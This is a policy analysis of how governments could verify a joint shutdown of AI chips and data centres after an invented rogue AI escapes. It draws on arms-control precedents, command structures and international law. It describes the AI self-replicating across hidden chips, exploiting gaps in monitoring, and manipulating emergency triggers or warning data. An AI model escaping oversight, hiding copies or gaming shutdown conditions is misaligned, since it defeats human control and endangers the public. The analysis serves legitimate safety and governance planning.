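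The first step is to find the chips, because nobody can confirm that a machine is off without knowing that it exists. At a known site, it is fairly easy to check whether the chips have power, and a chip without power cannot run anything. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) treat switching chips off as the trivial solution, but too costly except in an emergency or a short transition.

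Governments can partly check from abroad whether another country has cut its networks. Internet routing announcements are public, so engineers anywhere could see within minutes that a country's networks had disappeared, as Egypt's did in 2011. The announcements would not show whether a single building had kept a private cable or a satellite dish.

Deletion is the hardest to prove. Inspectors can confirm that a disk no longer holds the model by watching technicians overwrite or shred it, but this does not show whether anyone copied the disk beforehand. A stored copy fits on one ordinary drive, uses no power and gives off no heat.

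Nuclear inspectors have often had something physical to measure. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses this example to show that AI offers no comparable measurement. Its main concern is predicting whether an AI system will cause harm, but the same problem applies to finding a hidden file of model weights, which no detector can do.

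Scher and Thiergart suggest that one promising way to keep track of every copy of a model is to stop its weights from leaving a guarded data centre. In the invented case it is too late for that, so the governments would have to settle for evidence that any remaining copies have nothing to run on.

### How many copies could still run

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the world's stock of leading AI chips at 20.2 million, using data from the research group Epoch AI. The figure probably counts H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses the power of all AI chips as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Suppose governments switch off 99% of this stock, and one copy of the rogue AI needs eight chips:

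20,200,000 × 0.01 ÷ 8 = 25,250 copies

The real number would now be higher. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gives about the same total for chips sold by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were already operating. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total has grown at a similar rate, it will be near 50 million by the end of 2026, and a hidden 1% could run more than 60,000 copies. These figures are rough, and most of the uncertainty ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two.

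Hiding 1% might not be difficult. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. That is enough for 125,000 copies.

Most of these chips probably belong to small companies that no one has tried to list, and a hidden chip is only dangerous if a copy of the AI reaches it. But to leave too few chips for even one copy to run on, governments would have to find all but seven of the world's AI chips. Inspections could realistically show that no government had kept a large system running, but not that the AI was gone.

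### Watching data centres from outside

Governments can use satellites to look for large data centres without anyone's permission. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, almost all of which turns into heat, so it needs cooling equipment that looks too big for the building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images but missed the few smaller ones.

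Infrared images would help verify a shutdown because a large data centre cools once its chips are off. Analysts could compare images from before and after the deadline. However, satellites pass over only at intervals and clouds block their view, so one image of a cool site is weak evidence that the chips stayed off between images.

Outsiders already know where much of the world's AI compute is. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 86 sites that held an estimated 44% of global AI compute, up from 15% in the older data that Koopmanschap and Barten used. Intelligence agencies presumably know of more.

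Electricity records can also help to identify data centres, because a data centre uses about as much power at night as during the day, whereas most businesses use less. Cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories also use power steadily, and Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to make sure that nobody has secretly converted one. At a known data centre, a meter on the incoming line would show a shutdown immediately, but the reading would also fall if the operators switched to diesel generators. In the invented case, blackouts would make these readings harder to interpret, because every meter in a region without power would read zero.

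All these methods work less well at smaller sites. Scher and colleagues propose a timetable that starts with the largest clusters, because they are the easiest to find and hold most of the chips. The table gives the deadline for each size of site and the number of copies of the AI that a site of that size could run.

| Chips at the site (H100-equivalents) | Deadline for finding sites above this size | Copies it could run, at eight chips each | What an outsider could see |
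|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1,250 | Cooling towers or very large chillers |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 125 | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | Day 100 | 12 | Nothing unusual: the equipment fits in a 12-metre container |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 | Nothing unusual: a few servers in an ordinary room |

The treaty text is more ambitious than the timetable, since it gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Smaller clusters could stay outside the system. Scher and colleagues chose this limit because training a prohibited model on 16 such chips would take about two years. But 16 H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a one-terabyte model. The limit works well against secret training, but it would let a rogue AI run on small, legally unmonitored clusters all over the world.

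The 2026 papers also treat small sites as the main weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before any other part of a verification system. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) assumes that governments would know about the large clusters but might miss small secret ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

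### Registers, chips and inspectors

A chip register lists where each chip is, who owns it and its serial number. Under the draft treaty, governments would update their registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would visit a site and ask to see a random selection. If a government had secretly removed 1% of its registered chips, checking 300 at random would very probably expose it:

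1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

But inspectors can only sample registered chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so even an honest Chinese government might be unable to list every chip in the country.

Chips could also report their own location. A computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than:

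5 ms × 200 km/ms ÷ 2 = 500 km

Chips could similarly sign a record of the programs they have run. Both methods fail if someone extracts the key, because another machine can then answer in the chip's place. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough. They note that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's relevant security features alone. Replacing four million insecure H100s would cost about $120 billion.

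Reports from chips are also poorly suited to verifying a shutdown. A chip sends no reports if it is off or if someone has cut its network link, so missing reports could mean that a government had kept its promise, or that it had disconnected the chip and left it running.

Baker and colleagues do not rely on chips alone. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check an agreement by itself:

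- security features inside the chips
- taps on the links between chips, which record samples of the traffic
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs, for comparison with what the owner says the chips are doing
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- spying by national intelligence agencies

With several layers of checks, a government would have to evade them all at once to cheat. If it tampered with the sensors, for example, the technicians who did it could tell an inspector.

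Inspectors in the building are probably the most convincing check on a shutdown. They could confirm that operators had opened the main circuit breakers and stopped the generators, and could then put numbered seals on the switches and leave cameras behind. The draft treaty requires a power-down under continuous observation wherever other methods cannot give enough assurance. Barnett also treats a power-down as a last resort, but points out that governments might insist on one if they even suspected that someone could fool the monitoring. Inspectors, like the investigators looking for the cause, would have to bring their own equipment.

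Relying on whistleblowers requires no new technology, but they seem less likely to expose a breach of a shutdown than a secret training project. Baker and colleagues say the value of whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Training a leading model involves so many people that it would be hard to keep secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. But a handful of technicians could keep a few racks of servers running through a shutdown, and they might believe they were protecting their country.

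### What could work within hours

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how long governments would need to prepare several of these methods. Their estimates assume strong political support.

| Method | Preparation time | Use in the first hours of an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Under a year for a full system | Large known sites only |
| Register of chips | Under a year | None, unless it already exists |
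| Counting chips on site | Under a year | A few sites, if the host agrees |
| Joint monitoring of who and what enters or leaves a site | Under two years | None |
| Chips that report their location | Two to four years | None |
| Chips that show signs of tampering | One to five years | None |

Two years later, most of this preparation has not happened. Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress on secure chips by late 2025 and thought robust versions were still two to five years away. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work are the most likely to be usable at short notice.

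On the first day of the invented emergency, Washington and Beijing could watch the routing tables, point satellites at each other's largest data centres and ask each other for electricity readings. Each could also send staff already posted in the other's country. Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres, and with permission Chinese diplomats could drive there from Washington in about an hour to watch technicians cut the power. American consular staff in Shanghai could do the same. Even without training as inspectors, these staff could read a meter and send home a video.

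Proper inspection teams would take longer. The draft treaty's example of an easily accessible site is one within 12 hours of an international airport. If the AI's copies doubled every six hours, their number would quadruple in those 12 hours.

Arms-control treaties usually deal with mistrust in stages. Each side scraps some weapons, checks that the other has done the same, and then continues. A shutdown in stages would give the AI time to move to the machines that were still on. The governments would therefore need to agree on the checks beforehand, switch off together and inspect afterwards, so each would take its biggest risk before seeing any evidence that the others had complied.

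### What nuclear inspectors have managed

The IAEA has the largest permanent inspection system. Its inspectors compare each country's records of nuclear material with what they find on site. Scher and colleagues count more than 700 declared facilities under IAEA monitoring, with some 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The agency aims to notice within about a month if a state diverts enough plutonium for a bomb. That is quick enough for nuclear material, because a state needs time to turn it into a weapon, but too slow for an AI that can copy itself in minutes.

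The IAEA has also had trouble with undeclared sites. Inspectors were visiting Iraq's declared facilities in the 1980s while it ran a secret uranium enrichment programme, and discovered the programme's full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency also has little experience of inspecting the nuclear-armed states, which matter most here, because they have kept their weapons programmes outside its safeguards.

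Under the INF treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's designated sites for 13 years. Inspectors stationed outside a former missile factory could weigh vehicles leaving it, and in some cases x-ray them, but could not enter the factory. Guards at a data centre could similarly stop anyone from driving away with racks of chips, but they would be unlikely to catch someone leaving with a copy of the model on a pocket-sized drive.

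The START treaty of 1991 took nine years of on-and-off negotiation. The two sides exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons and data from missile tests, and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. Its successor, New START, allowed eighteen inspections a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

Those visits stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, and in 2023 Vladimir Putin formally suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. American officials then had to rely on satellites and other intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an official assessment that Russia may have gone over the warhead limit "by a small number during portions of 2024". Inspections might have settled the question. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the main limits for another year, without verification.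 President Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea but apparently never answered it, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

The United States and Russia no longer have the right to inspect each other's nuclear bases, and China has never allowed such inspections of its own. If the hypothetical emergency spread to Russia, inspectors would need new permission from a government that had recently sent them away.

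### Syria's chemical weapons, 2013–14

Rivals have occasionally organised inspections much faster. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States threatened to bomb Syria. Russia, Syria's main ally, proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the international ban on them, ran the operation jointly with the United Nations.

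| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 September 2013 | The United States and Russia agree on a plan in Geneva |
| 27 September | The OPCW and the UN Security Council approve it |
| 1 October | The first inspectors reach Damascus |
| 31 October | The OPCW confirms that Syria has disabled its declared production equipment, a day before the deadline |
| 31 December | Syria misses the deadline for shipping out the most dangerous chemicals |
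| 7 January 2014 | The first shipment leaves the port of Latakia |
| 23 June | The last declared chemicals leave |
| 18 August | An American ship finishes neutralising about 600 tonnes of them at sea |

Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals during a civil war in which Washington and Moscow supported opposite sides. Danish and Norwegian cargo ships carried the chemicals away, and Russian and Chinese warships helped escort them. One site was too dangerous to visit, so inspectors gave Syrian personnel a sealed camera that recorded where and when they used it. Governments could exchange similar cameras now for use in an AI emergency.

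The operation dealt only with what Syria had declared. Inspectors soon found gaps in the declaration. In April 2017, another sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint inquiry by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. After the government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said there might be more than 100 sites to investigate.

The first inspectors took 17 days to get into Syria, and removing the declared chemicals took more than nine months. This was very fast for disarmament, and the organisers had advantages they would lack in an AI emergency. The OPCW already had trained inspectors and agreed procedures, and Syria faced a threat of force from one great power and pressure from another. Nobody could put China or the United States in that position without risking a much larger war. Even so, Syria kept some of its weapons, which were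 bulkier and easier to detect than a file on a drive.

### Inspections and military secrets

Armed forces have found ways to let inspectors count weapons without seeing how they work. Under New START, inspectors could choose a missile at short notice and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads as long as the number stayed clear, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Inspectors at a secret data centre could likewise count covered racks and read a power meter without learning anything about the models or data inside.

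A power meter can show that a data centre is off, but not what it is running if it stays on. Neither government is likely to switch off the computers that run its air defences or sort its intelligence during an unexplained crisis. To check what those computers are running, the other side would need to examine their programs and data, which are what the military most wants to hide.

The draft treaty allows lighter inspections at sensitive sites, with more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. Scher and colleagues concede that other countries might see this as unfair. Lighter inspections could also leave a large gap. If governments exempted only 1% of the world's AI chips for military use, those chips could run the same 25,000 copies as in the earlier example.

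Monitoring equipment can itself arouse suspicion, since a sensor could contain a hidden transmitter or a means of sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, published design and take apart a random sample of the devices. They also consider using inspectors from a third country or an international body, whom governments may trust more than a rival's officials. But an outside body could take longer to set up and would not have the intelligence services of a major power.

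Even a list of military data centres is sensitive, because an enemy could use it to choose targets in a war. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons under START, but each had already found most of the other's missile silos by satellite. A small military data centre may still be secret.

A workable compromise would probably be to inspect commercial data centres and let military ones stay on if they disconnect from every outside network. Foreign inspectors could not fully confirm the disconnection, but each government would probably keep this promise anyway, because its armed forces would have strong reasons to keep a rogue AI out of their own systems.

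## Who could order a joint response

In most nuclear-armed states, one leader or a small council can order the use of nuclear weapons within minutes, but nobody has comparable authority to shut down commercial data centres. Those orders would have to come from ministries, regulators and the companies that own the buildings, sometimes under laws written for telephone networks. In the hypothetical emergency, the leaders of the United States, China and India could agree on a shutdown in one call and then spend hours finding out who has the power to carry it out.

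### Who commands the weapons and who controls the networks

| State | Who can order nuclear use | Who can restrict civilian networks or power | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The president alone | The president for communications lines, in war or under threat of war; the energy secretary for the grid, once the president declares an emergency | Little about nuclear orders; the reach of the communications power is untested |
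| China | The Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping | The State Council, China's cabinet | Whether the chairman can give the order alone |
| Russia | The president | The communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, which can take central control of internet traffic | Whether a second official has to confirm the order |
| France | The president | The prime minister, who can impose security measures on operators of vital infrastructure | How officers check and pass on the order |
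| Britain | The prime minister or a chosen deputy | Ministers, who can have the regulator Ofcom suspend a network | Who the deputies are |
| India | The Political Council of the Nuclear Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister | The home ministry for telecoms; the computer emergency agency, CERT-In, for directions to data centres | Who takes over if the leaders are dead or out of reach |
| Pakistan | The National Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister | The telecoms regulator, on the government's instructions | How much the army decides in practice |

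The US president identifies himself to military officers with a code and gives the order. Advisers can object, but none has a veto. Most of the formal steps that involve other people come before a crisis. One is the defence secretary's approval of the war plans, which *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, includes among the official elements of American decision-making.

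The president's powers over the internet are much less certain. A 1942 clause lets the president close communications lines, but only after proclaiming a state or threat of war, which would make it harder to begin a joint operation with Beijing. A 2015 law on the power grid fits better. It lets the energy secretary give orders to power companies once the president declares a grid security emergency. But the law covers a "malicious act using electronic communication", and a company that did not want to cut power could ask a court to decide whether software can act maliciously.

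In China, the Central Military Commission commands the armed forces, and the State Council can approve temporary limits on communications in a region during a major security incident. Xi Jinping leads the Communist Party and chairs the commission, so he could settle a dispute between the two bodies. Outsiders know little about how the commission would make a nuclear decision, and recent purges have made it harder to guess. By early 2026, investigations had left only Xi and one general in place from the seven-man commission appointed in 2022.

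Russia's nuclear doctrine gives the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff reportedly also have briefcases connecting them to the command system, and specialists disagree about whether one of them has to take part. In France, the president controls the weapons and the prime minister has the emergency powers over networks, and rival parties have several times held the two offices at once.

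India has published more than most nuclear-armed states about who can order nuclear use. According to Su and colleagues, only its Political Council can authorise it, with advice from an Executive Council. Pakistan's nuclear authority has a civilian chairman, but the army runs the weapons, and a constitutional amendment in November 2025 created the post of commander of strategic forces, who must come from the army. Israel has published nothing about its arrangements. A 2022 North Korean law gives all decisions on nuclear weapons to Kim Jong Un.

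### Companies and agencies

In the first hours, companies could do more than most of these officials, because a hosting company can usually close a fraudulent account under its terms of service, without a court order. But a company that receives a warning about thousands of machines has to weigh an unproven danger against the risk of angry customers and lawsuits, and might prefer to wait for a government order that protects it.

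A company can also refuse. In September 2022 Elon Musk turned down a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. A private owner made that decision during a war involving a nuclear-armed state. Owners of satellites and data centres would face similar choices in an AI emergency.

Companies have some duties to report incidents. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) compare the rules in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The European Union's voluntary code sets a two-day limit for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. In the invented case, Washington warns Beijing about twenty hours after the escape, before a company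 using all the time California allows would have reported it.

No single US agency is in charge of policy on AI and national security, which is spread across the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other bodies, according to AsiaOne. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate them. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition agency, among its heads. Trump said the force would consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). But he did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

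Having Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, lead the force has an advantage, because the intelligence agencies would see much of the evidence first. But it would be awkward if Beijing suspected that American spies had planted the AI on Chinese servers, because the official leading the American response would also oversee the spies. The US Treasury negotiated the incident channel with China, but it can't order a data centre in Virginia to shut down.

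Responsibility for AI diplomacy is clearer in China. The foreign ministry's arms-control department, which handles nuclear weapons and missiles, is also formally responsible for AI, AsiaOne reports. Its diplomats therefore already know the vocabulary of verification and confidence-building. But they have no authority over Chinese data centres, so they would have to pass on any request.

China handles domestic emergencies through a separate system. Chinese law divides the response into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery, and officials have used this division for earthquakes and epidemics. Zhang and colleagues report that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security alongside those dangers. That September, a national standards committee issued guidance for AI companies that sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. China could probably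 adapt this system to a rogue AI faster than the United States could create such a system. Still, Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparations for catastrophic AI risks underdeveloped, and find that existing rules mostly deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems.

A centralized system can also be slow to respond when the problem involves another country. In an article quoted by AsiaOne, Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said that Chinese officials avoid talking to Americans until the top leadership has agreed on a response, "which may take days if not longer". That would help explain the unanswered hotline calls. A Chinese engineer might isolate an infected server within minutes while diplomats were still waiting for permission to tell Washington.

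### What governments have said about human control

Governments have said much more about keeping AI out of nuclear decisions than about who would stop a runaway AI. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

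The first promise covers more than the Biden–Xi wording, which applies only to the decision itself. "Informing" a decision includes the warning data that reach the president, which matters in the hypothetical emergency, where a missile-warning network has lost part of its data. A leader who ordered a strike because an AI had corrupted the radar picture would still have complied with the Biden–Xi wording.

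Russia had made no comparable official commitment by October 2025, according to Su and colleagues. The closest it had come was a remark in December 2024 by Sergei Karakaev, the commander of its land-based missile forces, who said that replacing a human in the decision was "currently impractical" because the military had not fully studied the technology. His objection was technical, so better technology could remove it. India, Israel and North Korea had not taken a clear official position either. Pakistan, like the United States, Britain and France, had endorsed a 2024 conference document that supports human control.

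The P5 have never issued a joint declaration, although Su and colleagues think all five accept the principle in practice. They may interpret it differently. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023), which brought together experts from all five countries, found that each government supports keeping a "human in the loop" but that it was unclear how far their interpretations overlap. AsiaOne reports that the Chinese scholar Tianjiao Jiang has proposed a shared definition of meaningful human control, so that the United States and China cannot use the same words to justify different levels of automation.

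In November 2026, negotiators from the United States, China and Russia were discussing limits on AI in nuclear arsenals ahead of a summit in Shenzhen, according to a Hong Kong newspaper report summarised in The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026). The declaration that the three presidents released on 19 November, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), doesn't mention AI. In it, the presidents affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Vladimir Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

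The new dialogue could still take up AI. Officials from the P5 governments met again in New York in October, but those older talks are infrequent and have never included heads of state, as the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) explains. The new dialogue has the advantage that the people who would give the orders met in person in Shenzhen. However, the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps in their statement for managing nuclear risks.

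States without nuclear weapons have pushed for more, though some are wary of the principle of human control. At a UN conference on 4 December, 75 countries that support abolishing nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed states to keep those weapons under human control. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* that all nine boycotted the conference. But officials from non-nuclear states had earlier objected to including a sentence on human control in an American-led declaration on military AI. According to Su and colleagues, the officials feared that it might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate, and the United States left the sentence out.

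These promises would help in an AI emergency mainly by giving leaders some reason to believe that no machine on the other side can launch nuclear weapons by itself. They would be more reassuring if practical safeguards backed them, as the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues.

### Four ways to combine decisions

Governments that want to act together can consult and then decide separately, act in parallel on a plan they agreed on beforehand, follow one state's lead, or put their decisions under a joint command.

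| Arrangement | Speed | Trust it needs | Loss of sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, then act separately | Slow, with no common deadline | Little | None | NATO nuclear consultation |
| Act in parallel on an agreed plan | Fast once the plan exists | Some, since each must expect the others to act | Small | Joint interest-rate cuts in 2008 |
| Follow a lead state | Fast | A great deal, in one government | Large for everyone else | The UN force in Korea in 1950 |
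| Joint command | Fast only if members give up their vetoes | The most | The largest | A shared NATO nuclear fleet, never built |

In 1962 the United States told its NATO allies that it would consult them before using nuclear weapons if time and circumstances allowed. Since 1966 a committee of ministers, the Nuclear Planning Group, has discussed nuclear plans and policy. NATO says that a nuclear mission by the alliance needs the group's approval as well as authorisation from the US president and the British prime minister. But a US president could still use American weapons without waiting for the group, and France has never joined it. NATO's members are close allies with a permanent headquarters, so the United States and China are unlikely to promise each other more than this.

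Central banks did better with parallel action. On 8 October 2008, during the financial crisis, six of them, including the US Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank, announced simultaneous interest-rate cuts. China's central bank cut its rates the same day. Each bank decided under its own law, and none took orders from another. But they had advantages that governments would lack in an AI emergency. Their officials had known one another for years, anyone could see immediately whether a bank had cut its rate, and the effort would not have failed if one bank had dropped out.

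A lead state could move faster, because only one government has to decide. In July 1950 the UN Security Council asked countries defending South Korea to put their forces under American command. It could do so only because the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council and did not veto the request. In the invented case, the AI came from an American company, which would make the United States both the obvious leader and the government China trusted least. Beijing might accept American leadership on narrow technical matters, such as which fingerprint to search for, but it would not let Washington choose which Chinese buildings to black out.

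Even allies have failed to agree on joint command of nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States proposed a fleet of ships armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by sailors from several NATO countries. Sailors from seven nations tried out the idea on an American destroyer and worked together well enough, but their governments never agreed on who could order the missiles fired, and the plan was abandoned.

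A more modest version worked for a few weeks in the winter of 1999–2000. American and Russian officers sat together at an air force base in Colorado and watched missile-warning data, in case computers that misread the year 2000 produced a false alarm. They shared information but had no joint authority to give orders. The two governments then agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow but never opened it. A similar joint room for AI emergencies could support any of the arrangements except perhaps the loosest.

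Dual-key weapons show that joint authority is good at preventing one country from acting alone. From 1959 to 1963 Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles. A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Other arrangements were weaker than they sounded. In 1960 visiting members of Congress found allied aircraft in Europe loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a single American sentry. Their alarm helped persuade President Kennedy to order coded locks for the weapons.

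A key that two governments must turn prevents action much better than it produces action. Suppose that each of three governments has an 80% chance of approving a necessary shutdown in time, and a 5% chance of approving a disastrous one because of false information. If all three must agree, and they decide independently:

Chance of approving the necessary shutdown: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%

Chance of approving the disastrous one: 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.01%

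If each state decides separately, the chance that all three shut down is also 51%. But a refusal by one would not stop the other two, so the chance that nobody acts falls from 49% to less than 1%. The numbers are invented, and real governments would not decide independently, because the same forged evidence could fool them all. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that governments should let each state decide whether to isolate its own servers and reserve joint keys for tools that could do great harm by mistake, such as a hunter/killer AI that works across borders or a system for disabling chips remotely.

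Parallel action on an agreed plan therefore seems the best aim for nuclear-armed rivals. It avoids a slow debate during the emergency and leaves each government in charge of its own buildings. But they would have to negotiate the plan before an emergency, and so far none has published one.

### Authority given in advance

A plan works faster if leaders decide beforehand under what conditions subordinates may start it without asking. Governments call this pre-delegation. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious agents is a small corporate example.

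Nuclear history shows why leaders have wanted pre-delegation and why it frightens people. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower allowed some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack had cut them off from the president. Later presidents kept versions of these instructions. Lyndon Johnson had them changed after his advisers told him in October 1968 that they called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if he died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. The instructions called for this response even if the attack was small or accidental, or if only one of the two countries was responsible.

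Britain still relies on a form of pre-delegation. Each prime minister writes a letter to the commander of every nuclear missile submarine, with instructions in case an attack has destroyed the government. North Korea's 2022 law goes further and calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the country's command system. If a rogue AI interfered with that system, North Korea could mistake the interference for such an attack.

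Like Johnson's instructions, those for an AI emergency could commit a government to an action that no longer fits the facts. An AI could also learn which conditions trigger the instructions and create those conditions on purpose, perhaps to make a country cut off its own hospitals. Letting machines carry out the instructions would be worse. Jiang warns that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country could take this for an attack and retaliate. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other side's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure.

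Leaders could reduce these dangers by delegating only measures that are local and easy to reverse. A duty officer might be allowed to isolate a data centre for twelve hours, after which the order would lapse unless a minister renewed it. Cutting power to a city, or doing anything on another country's territory, would still need a leader's decision. Some companies would then lose half a day of business in a false alarm, which is expensive but tolerable if it happens rarely.

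### What international law allows

A government may shut down data centres on its own territory. Under the rules of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, it may also suspend international connections if it notifies the other members immediately. Legal problems arise when a state wants to stop copies of the AI in a country that has not agreed.

The UN Charter bans the use of force between states, except in self-defence against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorises it. It is doubtful whether a rogue AI's sabotage would count as an armed attack if no state had ordered it. The United States argues that it may defend itself against armed groups in a country that is unwilling or unable to stop them, and it used this argument to justify air strikes in Syria from 2014. Many governments reject the argument. Those that accept it have applied it to organisations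 of people, and applying it to an AI that nobody controls would stretch it further.

Deleting files on a foreign server probably falls short of force but could still violate the other state's sovereignty. International law allows countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts that pressure a state into ending its own illegal conduct. A state that unknowingly hosts the AI has done nothing illegal, but that may change once it knows. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. A warning through an incident channel would therefore have a legal effect, because a government that received the server addresses and did nothing could no longer say it had not known. How strictly this duty applies to computer networks is disputed.

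A state could also plead necessity. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in 2001:

- The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger.
- It must not seriously damage an essential interest of the states it affects, or of the international community.
- The state must not have contributed to the danger.
- Necessity can never excuse aggression.

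The commission's best-known example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters. After other methods failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the oil, and nobody protested. Deleting a rogue AI from a rented server might meet the same test if the host government could not be reached. The United States would have trouble meeting the condition that a state must not have contributed to the danger, since an American company released the AI under light American regulation. A high-altitude nuclear explosion would fail almost every condition.

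Such an explosion would also conflict with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States, Russia, Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel have joined it, but France, China and North Korea have not. American officials said in 1963 that the treaty did not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war. To rely on that reading, the United States would have to call the explosion an act of war, but it would want Russia and China to believe it was not one. Withdrawing from the treaty requires three months' notice.

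The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all nine nuclear-armed states have joined, is less of an obstacle. It bans putting nuclear weapons into orbit, and a missile that passes through space for a few minutes doesn't go into orbit. But the treaty also requires governments to consult before any activity in space that might seriously interfere with the activities of others, and radiation from a high-altitude nuclear explosion can wreck satellites.

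The Security Council could remove many of these problems. Once it finds a threat to international peace, it can order measures that bind every UN member, and the Charter's examples include cutting "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". The threat does not have to be a war. In 2014 the Council declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to peace. The Council can also act quickly. It passed its first resolution on the attacks of 11 September 2001 the following day. However, any permanent member that suspected a trick would veto such an order. Even if a resolution passed, officials in each country would still have to carry it out under their own laws.

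### The asteroid precedent

Governments have already discussed whether one country might need to set off a nuclear explosion in space for everyone's benefit. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth with little time left, a nuclear device might be the only thing powerful enough to deflect it. Lawyers in this field, which space agencies call planetary defence, have worked on the same treaties.

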